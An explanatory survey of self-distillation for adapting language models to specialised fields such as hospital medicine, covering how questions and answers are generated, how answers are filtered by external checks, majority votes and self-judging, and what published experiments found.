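# Self-distillation for adapting a language model to a specialised domain without RLHF

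## What self-distillation is and how a pipeline is built

Self-distillation means training a language model on its own output. One use is to adapt a general model to a field such as medicine, chemistry or programming, where expert-written answers are scarce or expensive. The model drafts answers to questions in the field, a filter discards the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. Nobody has to write an answer or say which of two answers is better.

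This is attractive to places like Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland. Its rules keep patient data away from outside services, so Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, used the hospital's own server to test six small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The best of them were nearly perfect at finding a planted sentence in a discharge letter. On a harder task, picking out immune-related side effects in letters from the cancer department, the top F1 score was 0.35, where 1 is perfect. Clinicians mostly rated the models' patient summaries and decision support between dissatisfied and neutral. Small models have also done worse outside this hospital. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of fourteen models on medical questions, the smaller models trailed their larger counterparts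 by 8.7 percentage points.

*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) lists the drawbacks for a hospital of renting a larger model: patient data generally cannot leave the institution, fees add up with every query, and the vendor's model does not stay fixed. Self-distillation is one of the few options left for a hospital that has an open-weight model and thousands of unanswered clinical questions, but no budget for specialists to write the answers. The method saves expert labour but still takes computing power, and Xu and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their study because many health care institutions lack the machines for it.

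### Basic terms

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), adjusts the model to make each token of a given answer more probable after the question and the tokens before it. It minimises the sum of −log p(token | question, earlier tokens) over the whole answer.

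SFT is simple and stable but rigid. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that it treats every word other than the given one as equally wrong. If the reference answer reads "begin with a low dose", a model that favoured "start with a low dose" gets no credit for it.

Distillation replaces the fixed answer with a model's output. The model that supplies the targets is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. In self-distillation, the two are the same model or nearly so. Zhu and colleagues' definition allows the teacher to be the model itself, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. The different input is very important in recent work. A copy of the model that has a worked solution or a textbook page in its prompt will often predict a better answer than a copy that has only the question. This extra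 material is called privileged context, and the student can learn from the copy that has it without receiving the material.

The student can train on the teacher's finished text, by SFT, or on the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Training on probabilities requires a number for how far apart two sets of predictions lie, and the usual choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For teacher probabilities P and student probabilities Q it is

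D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · ln( P(w) / Q(w) ),

with the sum running over all possible next words w. Take a case with only two. After "The patient's potassium is", the teacher gives "high" a probability of 0.9 and "low" 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, it falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero only when the two agree exactly. The order of the two models makes a difference, since swapping them in the first case gives 0.51. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain the effect on training. With the teacher first (forward KL), the student has to cover everything the teacher finds likely. With the student first (reverse KL), the penalty falls on words that the student favours and the teacher finds unlikely.

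Training is on-policy when it uses text the student has just written, and off-policy when the text comes from anywhere else, such as a textbook, another model or an older copy of the student. Song and Zheng show why this matters with the example of a student solving a mathematical problem. If the student takes a wrong intermediate step, the reference solution doesn't show how to continue from there. A teacher that scores the student's own text can provide some guidance, although that guidance can be misleading when the teacher has to continue from the student's mistake.

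### The four stages

Published methods differ a lot in detail, but most fit one outline. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed loop in which a model acquires data, selects from it and trains on the selection, with additional components for evaluation and for improving answers at inference time. When adapting a model to a specialised domain, splitting data acquisition into two parts is convenient and gives four stages.

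1. Questions. The hospital in the example already has them. Otherwise the model writes them, from scratch or from documents in the field.
2. Answers. The model answers each question, often many times over, and sometimes with a document or a solution in its prompt.
3. Filtering. Some rule keeps certain answers and drops the others. It may be an external check, meaning one that does not depend on the model in training, such as a compiler for code or a known result for a chemistry problem. It may also be self-judging, in which the model rates its own outputs.
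4. Training. The model trains on what survives, either on the text or on a teacher's probabilities.

One pass through the stages is a round. A pipeline can stop after one round or run another, with the updated model producing the next batch.

On-policy self-distillation can also merge stages. The student writes an answer and an informed copy of the same model immediately scores each word, so there may be no stored dataset or separate filter. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, trace this design to the hypothesis that evaluating an answer is easier than generating one. They say it typically needs 40 to 60 per cent less graphics memory than on-policy distillation from a separate teacher, which matters to an institution with only a few old processors.

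How much outside help a pipeline can use and still count as self-distillation is partly a matter of taste. Yang and colleagues allow verifiers, reward models and even separate teacher models, as long as the loop runs without people. That definition is too broad for judging what a model can gain from its own output. Ordinary distillation, in which a stronger model labels a hospital's reports and a smaller one trains on the labels, is plainly not self-distillation. The medical model described in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) is harder to classify. Its developers built it for hospitals that must keep everything on their premises. They used rewards to train one specialist model for each of four categories of task, then distilled the specialists into a single student. The rewards account for much of the model's performance, so its good scores are weak evidence for self-distillation alone.

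### What "without RLHF" means

Many chat models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, people compare answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict which answers they prefer. Finally, the language model trains to write answers that score well with the reward model, usually with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model. Most of the cost comes from human labor, and Yang and colleagues cite the scarcity and cost of expert annotation as a main reason to seek alternatives.

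"Without RLHF" means that nobody collects new human preference data during the adaptation. The starting model may already have had preference training. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) compares five small models on clinical questions, and the developers of one had applied both SFT and RLHF before releasing it. Another, Meditron-7B, had only extra training on medical text and had never learned to follow instructions. A pipeline that starts from a preference-trained model inherits a good deal of human judgment about what a helpful answer looks like, and it would be a mistake to credit the pipeline with all of it. A pipeline without RLHF can still use reinforcement learning, with rewards that come from a compiler or a known answer.

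### From smaller students to equal ones

The idea is older than language models. In 1996 Leo Breiman and Nong Shang trained a single decision tree to imitate a collection of trees, and in 2006 Rich Caruana and collaborators did something similar with neural networks. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the word "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to move the abilities of a large model, or of several models together, into one small enough to deploy. They saw that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers contain information that a plain label omits. For example, a teacher shown a picture of a BMW might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times greater than it gives "carrot".

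"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports experiments on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In a further experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. After they corrected one parameter, its bias against answering "3", it classified 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set correctly. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

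In earlier work, the teacher had always been more capable than the student. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained students of exactly the same size as their teachers, and most of the students did better. On CIFAR-100, a test of sorting images into 100 categories, one network's error rate fell from 17.69 to 16.69 per cent. A chain of three students, each trained on the one before, had error rates of 16.62, 16.44 and 16.72 per cent, so nearly all the gain came at the first step. A small language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, fell from 71.87 to 68.56. But the language students, unlike the image ones, worked only when they trained on the real text alongside the teacher's predictions.

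Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, called the success of self-distillation a "mystery", because the procedure receives no new information about the task. They explained it for a simple setting, fitting a curve to data with a penalty on complicated curves. The fitted curve is a sum of components, and each round of fitting multiplies a component by d/(c + d), where d is fixed for that component and c reflects the strength of the penalty. If c stays at 0.1 (in the actual analysis it changes from round to round), a component with d = 1 keeps 91 per cent of its size after one round and 75 per cent after three, while one with d = 0.1 keeps 50 per cent and then 12.5 per cent. Components with small d therefore shrink fastest. This improves the model if they are noise but harms it if they are real structure, which is why a few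 rounds may help and more may hurt.

Self-training developed differently in language models. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common pattern as generate-then-filter. In 2022, STaR kept chains of reasoning that ended in the correct answer, Constitutional AI filtered by written principles, and other work kept the answers that most of a model's attempts agreed on. Self-Instruct, from the same year, had a model write its own instructions. By 2024, models were judging their own answers over several rounds. Context distillation, a separate line of work, trained a model to behave without a prompt as it had behaved with one. The methods of 2026 mostly combine context distillation with on-policy training. One of them is Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), in which the teacher's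 privileged context is an expert demonstration.

### Where an improvement could come from

Smoothing out noise may explain why an image classifier improves, but it is a much less obvious explanation for how a language model gets better at medicine by training on its own outputs. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes this difficulty in terms of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that self-training cannot create information that the model does not already contain.

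They answer that the information may be present but hard to reach. Finding the most probable answer is computationally intractable in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy. A model may therefore recognise good answers more reliably than it produces them. In a process they call sharpening, one samples many answers, keeps the one the model scores highest and fine-tunes the model on it. This helps only to the extent that the model's confidence correlates with correctness.

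The improvement could come from four sources. With selection, the model trains only on its better answers. With privileged context, a copy of the model that is given extra information corrects a copy that lacks it. Extra computation, such as 32 attempts at a question instead of one, can find an answer that the model is then trained to give on its first attempt. Outside documents can supply facts that the model never had.

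A single method may draw on several of these. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) gave a model 83 competition mathematics questions without answers. The model attempted each question 32 times, and the most common final answer was treated as correct. A frozen copy of the model then received one of the solutions that reached that answer and scored all 32 attempts word by word. Training raised average accuracy on a single attempt from 66.0 to 76.5 per cent, only 0.4 points below the result with verified solutions. These scores are for the 83 questions used in training, but accuracy on a separate set of graduate-level science questions also rose, from 43.9 to 48.9 per cent. Training made the model worse where a large majority of attempts agreed on a wrong answer.

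A small experiment in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) found no such improvement. The learner had to recover a hidden rule from data generated by that rule. Training on self-generated evidence left accuracy at 0.538, about where it began, even though the learner stayed perfectly consistent with everything it had accepted. Accuracy reached 0.990 when independent observations replaced that evidence. The two results are compatible if the mathematics model could already solve many of the problems some of the time, whereas the learner started with no knowledge of the hidden rule. The hospital therefore needs to know which of its questions the model can sometimes answer. It also needs a way to tell when an answer is right, and counting votes requires a short final answer, which many clinical questions do not have.

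## Generating questions and answers in the field

A hospital with thousands of clinical questions on file can use those and have the model write only the answers. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) similarly took about 88,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming, discarded the original answers, and had a model write one to eight new answers to each. Real questions are especially useful because they cover roughly the subjects the model will face in use. Many organisations have no such collection, so the model has to write the questions too.

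### From seed examples to thousands of tasks

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, showed how a model can generate tasks and answers from a small set of examples. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks. At each step, they prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions, six written by people and two generated by the model, and it continued the list. It then generated an input and output for each new instruction. To keep the instructions varied, they added a new one to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words they share in the same order. The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples.

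One of the researchers reviewed 200 of the examples and found that 92 per cent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 per cent of the outputs were correct. Training on the examples still raised GPT-3's average ROUGE-L score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on private user data and human annotations scored 40.8.

Before this training, GPT-3 mostly answered instructions with irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop. The training taught it to respond to instructions at all, and an example with a wrong answer can teach that nearly as well as one with a right answer. A current chat model already follows instructions, so training one for a specialised domain on data with this many errors is unlikely to produce a similar gain.

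The model that writes the questions can be much smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. *REFINE-AF* (2025) used 175 seeds with open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and examined 15,000 instructions from each. Many closely resembled the ones GPT-3.5 writes.

People can supply just a list of topic names instead of seed examples, and On-Policy Self-Training starts from prompts of this kind. This saves effort, but the model has no example of a useful question in the field.

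### Self-Specialization in biomedicine

Kang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Specialization*, applied the seed method to a single field. They started from the observation that general instruction training hardly helps in medicine. The base model LLaMA-65B had an average F1 score of 43.9 out of 100 on ten biomedical datasets, which included answering questions, picking out disease names and detecting drug interactions. Alpaca and Dromedary, two versions of LLaMA-65B with general instruction training, scored 46.4 and 45.1. Kang and colleagues suspected that the model already had medical knowledge, mixed in with everything else, and that examples from the field would bring it out.

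The 80 seed examples came from existing biomedical datasets, and each had an instruction, a passage and a response. The base model, MPT-30B, was given three of these at a time with a request for 20 varied biomedical tasks. The prompt discouraged repeated verbs and called for a mixture of questions and commands, each one or two sentences long, with realistic inputs instead of placeholders. The prompt for the answers began "You are a biomedical domain expert" and contained no examples, because a randomly chosen seed would rarely match the new task. In the main biomedical experiment, the model could also use abstracts retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical papers.

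The published samples show what came out. Some are usable, but several have faults:

| Task and input the model wrote | Answer the model wrote | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Name other side effects of phentermine, besides nausea | A long list with both anorexia and increased appetite | Two entries conflict |
| List drugs for a symptom; the input asks for the signs of leptospirosis | Symptoms, then a differential diagnosis that includes leptospirosis | No drugs, and the disease appears as an alternative to itself |
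| Decide whether an article shows that a poppy extract inhibits cancer cell migration more than invasion | Yes | The article makes no such comparison |
| Decide whether a premise about ocean acidification supports a hypothesis | Two sentences about a vitamin, malaria and a protein | Unrelated to the task |

Kang and colleagues did not filter any of this automatically. In a preliminary trial they removed poor examples by hand, saw no noticeable improvement, and concluded that the bad examples might even help by preventing overfitting. They trained on 5,000 examples using a form of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Training took a few hours on one processor.

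With no worked examples in the prompt, MPT-30B's average F1 rose from 25.2 to 36.6. With five, it rose from 30.2 to 48.4, which put it ahead of all the 65-billion-parameter models. But nearly half of that 18-point gain came from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, on which the base model scored 8.8 and the trained model scored 95.2. The base model was far below chance because it often wrote something other than yes or no. Without that dataset, the five-example average still rose from 32.6 to 43.2.

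So part of the gain came from learning what form an answer should take. The seeds included examples from the training portions of the test datasets, and the first 100 training examples, which were mostly seeds, produced a sharp rise. This may also be why removing bad examples made little difference, since a false list of side effects still teaches the model to answer with a list. A hospital needs the list to be true, so this result is a poor reason to skip filtering.

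There is some support for the idea that the knowledge was already in the model. In a comparison without worked examples in the prompt, a single round of training brought the average to 34.6 with PubMed abstracts and 33.7 without them. However, the self-specialised model averaged only 52.2, even when Kang and colleagues took its best score on each dataset, while a model that other researchers had trained on more than 140,000 human-labelled examples averaged 63.2. The largest gap was in picking out anatomical terms, where the self-specialised model scored 21.3 and the other model 84.6. The test sets may have differed slightly.

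*Self-MoE* (2024) extends the method to several areas at once. It has the base model generate data for each area, trains a separate LoRA module on each dataset, and then trains a router to combine the modules. A hospital could use one module for oncology letters and another for drug interactions, instead of fitting both into the same small set of weights.

### Writing tasks from concepts in programming

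We can learn little from biomedical experiments about which step of the generation process matters, because nobody can easily check thousands of medical answers. In programming, a computer can check an answer by running it. Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) used this to study each step separately in *SelfCodeAlign*.

Filtering reduced 5 million documented Python functions from a public collection of code to 250,000 by removing duplicates, badly documented functions and code with type errors. The model extracted concepts such as pattern matching or data type conversion from each function. It then wrote a new task from those concepts, a randomly chosen difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and a type of program, without using the original code. The prompts contained 21 worked examples. For each task, the model wrote several answers, each with its own tests, and ran them in a protected environment.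 One answer that passed its tests went into the training data.

Training on the resulting 74,000 examples raised CodeQwen1.5-7B's score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, from 45.7 to 67.1 per cent. People usually cite this gain, but it somewhat overstates the method's benefit. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent contest problems, the same training raised the score only from 21.8 to 23.4 per cent.

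The tests on individual steps used a smaller set of seeds, and the full pipeline scored 65.2 per cent with that set. When the model wrote tasks directly from the code, without first listing concepts, it scored 59.8. Wei and colleagues think that a raw code snippet in the prompt is an unfamiliar format that distracts the model. Taking concepts from random snippets instead of carefully selected functions gave a score of 64.0, so the concept step mattered more than the quality of the seeds. The method may therefore suit people who have a list of topics but few good examples, although the concepts here came from real code.

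Running the tests also helped. Training on answers chosen at random gave 61.6 per cent, and training on answers that had all failed their tests gave 57.9, still well above the model's starting point of 45.7. This fits the evidence from biomedicine that a model can learn form from flawed examples. Unlike in biomedicine, correctness also made a measurable difference. The check is imperfect because the model also wrote the tests, and some of them are wrong.

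Wei and colleagues also trained the model on answers to the same 74,000 tasks from GPT-4o, a stronger model. It scored 65.9 per cent, slightly less than the 67.1 it reached with its own answers. But GPT-4o's answers had not been filtered by the tests, so this compares filtered with unfiltered data as much as it compares the two sources. In a cleaner comparison, a small model, StarCoder2-3B, scored 35.4 after training on its own data, 34.1 with data from a slightly better model and 42.1 with data from a much better one. A model's own data can therefore work as well as data from a slightly better model, but data from a much better model is preferable where one is available.

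### Better answers than the model usually gives

Training the model on its typical answers would probably do little to improve it. Researchers have found four main ways to get better answers from it.

The simplest method is to sample several answers to each question and train on the correct ones. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used this method as a baseline. With four attempts at each of 15,000 questions, it raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, from 49.8 to 54.3 per cent across eight tests of mathematics and programming. On the hardest test, a set of olympiad problems, the score rose only from 9.8 to 11.3 per cent. A smaller gain is expected on hard problems, because a question on which every attempt fails adds nothing to the training data.

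#### A hint with the correct answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) also made use of the questions the model got wrong. Their method needs known final answers but not worked solutions. The model saw a few examples of step-by-step reasoning, then reasoned its way to an answer for each question, and they kept the reasoning that ended correctly. For each question it got wrong, they put the correct answer in the prompt and had the model write reasoning that led to it, a step they call rationalisation. For example, given the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" with "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model might write that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense of the choices. The training data include this explanation but leave out the hint, as if the model had found the answer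 unaided.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent when prompted with examples of reasoning. Several rounds of training on its own correct reasoning raised its score to 68.8 per cent, and adding the hinted explanations raised it to 72.5. GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0 per cent after training to give answers directly. One round of training with hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from below 1 per cent to 32 per cent.

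Hints helped much less with school mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems, was 10.1 per cent without them and 10.7 per cent with them, and hinted solutions covered only another 0.5 per cent of the training questions. Knowing the answer to a word problem doesn't make the intermediate steps much easier to find.

A correct answer also does not guarantee good reasoning. On a question with five choices, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found explanations that only restated the question, such as "the answer must be something that does X, and this does X". When they sampled more randomly instead of giving hints, the models got worse, because more of the correct answers followed from faulty reasoning. They warn that tasks where guesses often succeed, such as yes-or-no decisions, produce many poor explanations. Many clinical questions have this form.

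#### Revising a draft

In the method of He and colleagues, the model drafts an answer, which is checked against the known final answer. If the draft is wrong, the text "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over" is added after it and the model continues from there. If the draft is right, the model rephrases it, which usually makes it shorter.

In the first of two training phases, the model drafted answers to 10,000 questions and wrote three revisions of each draft. About half the drafts were correct. Supervised fine-tuning on about 6,000 revisions that reached the right answer then taught the model both to revise a given draft and to write the whole sequence of draft, correction and revision by itself. This phase is necessary because the original model was poor at revising. A second attempt added only 1.1 percentage points to its accuracy on competition problems, compared with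 5.0 points after training. The drawback is that the model's answers became very long.

The second phase shortens the answers. The student answers a new question once. A frozen copy of the model from the first phase is given that answer and whether it was correct. The copy supplies next-word probabilities at each position, and the student trains to match them. When an answer was wrong, most of the difference between the two models' probabilities was in a small share of the words, so a single right-or-wrong mark gave feedback on particular steps. In one published example, the difference was mostly in the words of a mistaken argument from symmetry.

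The first phase raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score from 49.8 to 57.6 per cent, and the second raised it to 60.3 with answers about half as long as after the first. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct went from 41.1 to 50.3 and then to 51.5. Sampling answers and keeping only the correct ones reached just 54.3 and 46.7 for the two models with a similar amount of generated text, so failed attempts also appear to be useful for training. He and colleagues tested only models that give fairly short answers. They caution that models trained to reason at length make false starts as part of a productive search, and a teacher could mistake these for errors. They also leave open how to apply the method where no one can check the final answer.

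#### Steering the model's activations

Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, changed the model's internal calculations while it generated text. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token has two vectors, or long lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The key affects how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. The aim is to keep the parts of these vectors that affect whether the answer is right and remove the rest.

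To find those parts, Hao and colleagues used a set of questions with known answers, less than 5 per cent the size of the training data. They measured how a small change in each key and value would affect the model's error on just the tokens that determine whether an answer is correct. The steered model replaces each key k with kVVᵀ, where the columns of the matrix V are the few directions in which changes mattered most, and treats values in the same way. In two dimensions, if only the horizontal direction matters, the vector (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). They did this at two layers of the model and collected one steered answer per question. They then switched the steering off and fine-tuned the original model on the unfiltered answers.

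Training on steered answers raised the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the smallest of five models, from 11 to 23 per cent, while training on unsteered answers raised it to 17 per cent. Across the five models, training on steered answers improved 14 of 15 results on datasets not used in training, compared with 7 for unsteered answers.

It is less clear whether the method isolates a particular ability, as its name suggests. When Hao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions instead of mathematics to find the directions and train the smallest model, its GSM8K score rose to 26.7 per cent, higher than with mathematics. Some starting scores are also strangely low. Hao and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Instruct at 30 per cent on GSM8K, while He and colleagues measured a model of the same name at 91 per cent on MATH, which has harder problems. Perhaps the test penalised long or badly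 formatted answers, and steering mostly made them shorter and better formatted. In the published sample, the steered output is shorter and contains less explanation than the ordinary output. If this is why the scores rose, a model that already formats its answers well would gain less.

### Sharpening

The sharpening that Huang and colleagues described moves probability towards good answers the model could already produce, so the range of questions it can solve stays the same or shrinks. Researchers check for this by comparing how often the model succeeds on one attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in several attempts, such as eight. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is 57 per cent when p is 10 per cent.

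Suppose the model usually answers question A correctly, occasionally answers question B correctly and never answers question C correctly. The table shows what two idealised kinds of training would do.

| | A | B | C | Average, one try | Average, any of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 0% | 23% | 52% |
| After training on the most common answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
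| After training on correct answers | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 67% |

Training on the most common answer improves the result on a single try, but the model loses the ability to solve B, because its most common answer to B was wrong. Training on correct answers improves both averages, but neither method helps with C.

He and colleagues found that their method also raised success within eight attempts on mathematics tests, and took this to mean that it does more than sharpen. That may not follow, because in the last row of the table success within eight attempts rises from 52 to 67 per cent even though the model has improved only on questions it could already answer one time in ten. Their result does rule out the kind of narrowing in the middle row. Showing that a model can solve problems it could not solve before would require many more attempts per question, perhaps hundreds, so that even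 a rare success before training would show up.

For many practical purposes sharpening is enough. A doctor who asks a question once benefits if the model gives its best answer every time.

### Repetition, gaps and difficulty

A model that writes its own questions tends to repeat itself. The usual remedy, from *Self-Instruct*, is to discard questions whose wording is too similar to that of earlier ones. *SeRL* (2025) uses the same similarity threshold of 0.7 for generated mathematics problems. Because this filter compares only wording, it can miss questions that test the same fact. For example, "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" and "How much acetaminophen can an adult safely take in 24 hours?" would both pass because they share almost no words.

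Gaps in the generated questions are harder to notice than repetition. Kang and colleagues also tried their method in finance, using 90 seeds and LLaMA-2 7B. The average score over ten datasets rose from 33.1 to 46.0, but the score on ConvFinQA, which involves conversations about figures in financial tables, fell from 28.8 to 20.9. At most 2 per cent of the generated examples resembled that task, even though the seeds included examples of it. The average can therefore improve while training damages a skill that the generated questions largely missed.

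Gaps can also occur within a single type of question. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-3 wrote inputs for a task about detecting grammatical errors, nearly all of its sentences were grammatical. They fixed this by having the model list the possible answers first and then write an input to fit each one. A hospital could do the same for immune-related side effects by having the model write some letters that contain one and some that do not. The random choice of difficulty and program type in SelfCodeAlign serves a similar purpose. In both cases, the person who designs the prompts builds in the variety instead of relying on what the model tends to write.

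Very easy and very hard questions teach a model little. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the answers a model gets right unaided are the ones it was already most confident about, so they provide a weak training signal. They also note that, without hints, improvement stops once the model fails to solve any new questions. "SeRL" uses a filter meant to exclude both kinds of question. The model answers each question several times, and the filter drops the question if too large or too small a share of the attempts agree on the most common answer. Agreement is, however, only a rough guide to difficulty. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the filter removes the question as too easy. This keeps the wrong answer out of the training data, but it also discards a question that the model confidently gets wrong.

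## Filtering the generated data

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 60 per cent of them are right. A filter that passes 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones keeps 540 right answers and 120 wrong ones. It discards 60 right answers but raises the share of right answers in the training data from 60 to 82 per cent.

The same filter does worse on harder questions. If only 20 per cent of the answers were right, it would leave 180 right and 240 wrong, so most of the training data would be false. The filter always multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by the same factor, here 90/30 = 3, so the result depends heavily on the starting ratio. A filter that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves the ratio unchanged, however strict it is.

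Judging therefore has to be more reliable than generating, meaning that the accepted answers must be right more often than the model's answers overall. The difference between these two accuracy rates is the generation-verification gap, which is 22 percentage points in the first example. A filter can have a large gap even if it rejects most of the right answers. If it accepted 100 of the 600 right answers and none of the wrong ones, every answer it kept would be right. A hospital could estimate the gap by having a clinician mark a few hundred answers and comparing the marks with the filter's decisions.

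### External checks

A compiler, a test or a known answer is the most dependable kind of filter because it is unaffected by the model's misconceptions. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. They first trained Qwen3-14B on 111 complete projects for Godot, a game engine. The model then wrote 888 new projects, and a strict filter kept those that launched without an error. Adding 67 of these to the training data raised the share of clean launches from 8.8 to 13.6 per cent on types of game the model had never trained on.

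A lenient filter, which only opened each project and ignored programming errors, accepted 887 of the 888. Zhou and colleagues trained the model on 67 projects that had passed this filter, 54 of which were broken. The gain disappeared, and the model's projects launched cleanly 8.6 per cent of the time.

They then varied the share of correct answers directly, using a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and programming exercises with hidden tests. Each training set had 1,300 model-written answers to the same problems.

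| Training answers that passed every test | Gain on new problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain is nearly proportional to the share of correct answers. If this held in other fields, the filter in the opening example would provide about four-fifths of the benefit of perfect data.

Accepting wrong answers did much more harm than rejecting correct ones. Replacing a quarter of the correct answers with wrong ones lowered the score by 1.6 points. Removing three-quarters of the correct answers to each problem, and filling their places from the remaining correct ones, had almost no effect. A filter that is too strict is therefore better than one that is too lenient, as long as enough answers survive and every question keeps at least one. This applies to supervised fine-tuning, where rejected answers are left out of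 the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model learns to avoid rejected answers, so rejecting a correct one is harmful.

Generating more answers did not make up for a weak filter. Going from 8 to 32 attempts per problem added 1.6 points with the strict filter, but made no measurable difference with a filter that accepted partly working programs.

External checks catch only the errors they test for. After three rounds of training, about 42 per cent of the Godot projects launched, but only about 14 per cent both launched and matched the description of the game. Similarly, software that confirms a dose is within the permitted range does not show that the patient needs the drug.

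Filtering also matters more where the model fails more often. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports a comparison for command-line agents, using attempts written by a separate teacher model. On one set of tasks, removing the 28 per cent of attempts that failed barely changed the score (56.4 against 56.0). On a harder set, about half the attempts failed, and removing them raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4.

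### Agreement among the model's own answers

When no outside check exists, the simplest substitute is a majority vote, which keeps only the answers that match the model's most common answer to the same question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that the most common answer was right more often than a single attempt on three test sets, so voting can produce a generation-verification gap without outside information.

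Voting removes slips, because a model that makes an arithmetic mistake in one attempt will often avoid it in the next, but it does not remove misconceptions. On a question with two possible answers, if each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority of nine independent attempts is right 73 per cent of the time. If each attempt has a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right only 27 per cent of the time.

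Like *SeRL*, *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026) skips questions on which the model's attempts disagree too much, with a default threshold of half the attempts. But fewer than 10 per cent of the usable attempts disagreed with the vote, so voting had little to correct. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) applies a similar test to questions the model has written itself, keeping a question only if the model reaches the same answer when it starts again from scratch.

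*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering by a vote among eight attempts with filtering by known answers, using Qwen3-8B and mathematics problems. It counted equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5 as the same so that they would not split the vote. A hospital would need to do the same for paracetamol and acetaminophen. In single training runs, filtering by vote seemed to do less harm than filtering by known answers to the model's performance on problems it could already solve, but repeated runs did not support this.

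Neither filter helped much with the hardest problems. The untrained model had solved 22 of the competition problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Training on its own answers clearly improved its results on at most two of these, while training on answers from a much larger model improved its results on 8 to 11.

Xu, Yan and colleagues also showed that chance can easily be mistaken for learning. They tested an untrained model twice on the same 200 problems, with one answer per problem each time. In the second test, the model solved six problems it had missed in the first and missed nine it had solved.

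### Self-judging

Many clinical questions have no short answer to count, so the model has to rate its own answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works. They sampled 128 answers to each question and had the same model either label each one correct or incorrect, or reason about it and give it a score. Their models had no chat training. The most common score was 10 out of 10 for every model they examined, so a low threshold would keep nearly every answer.

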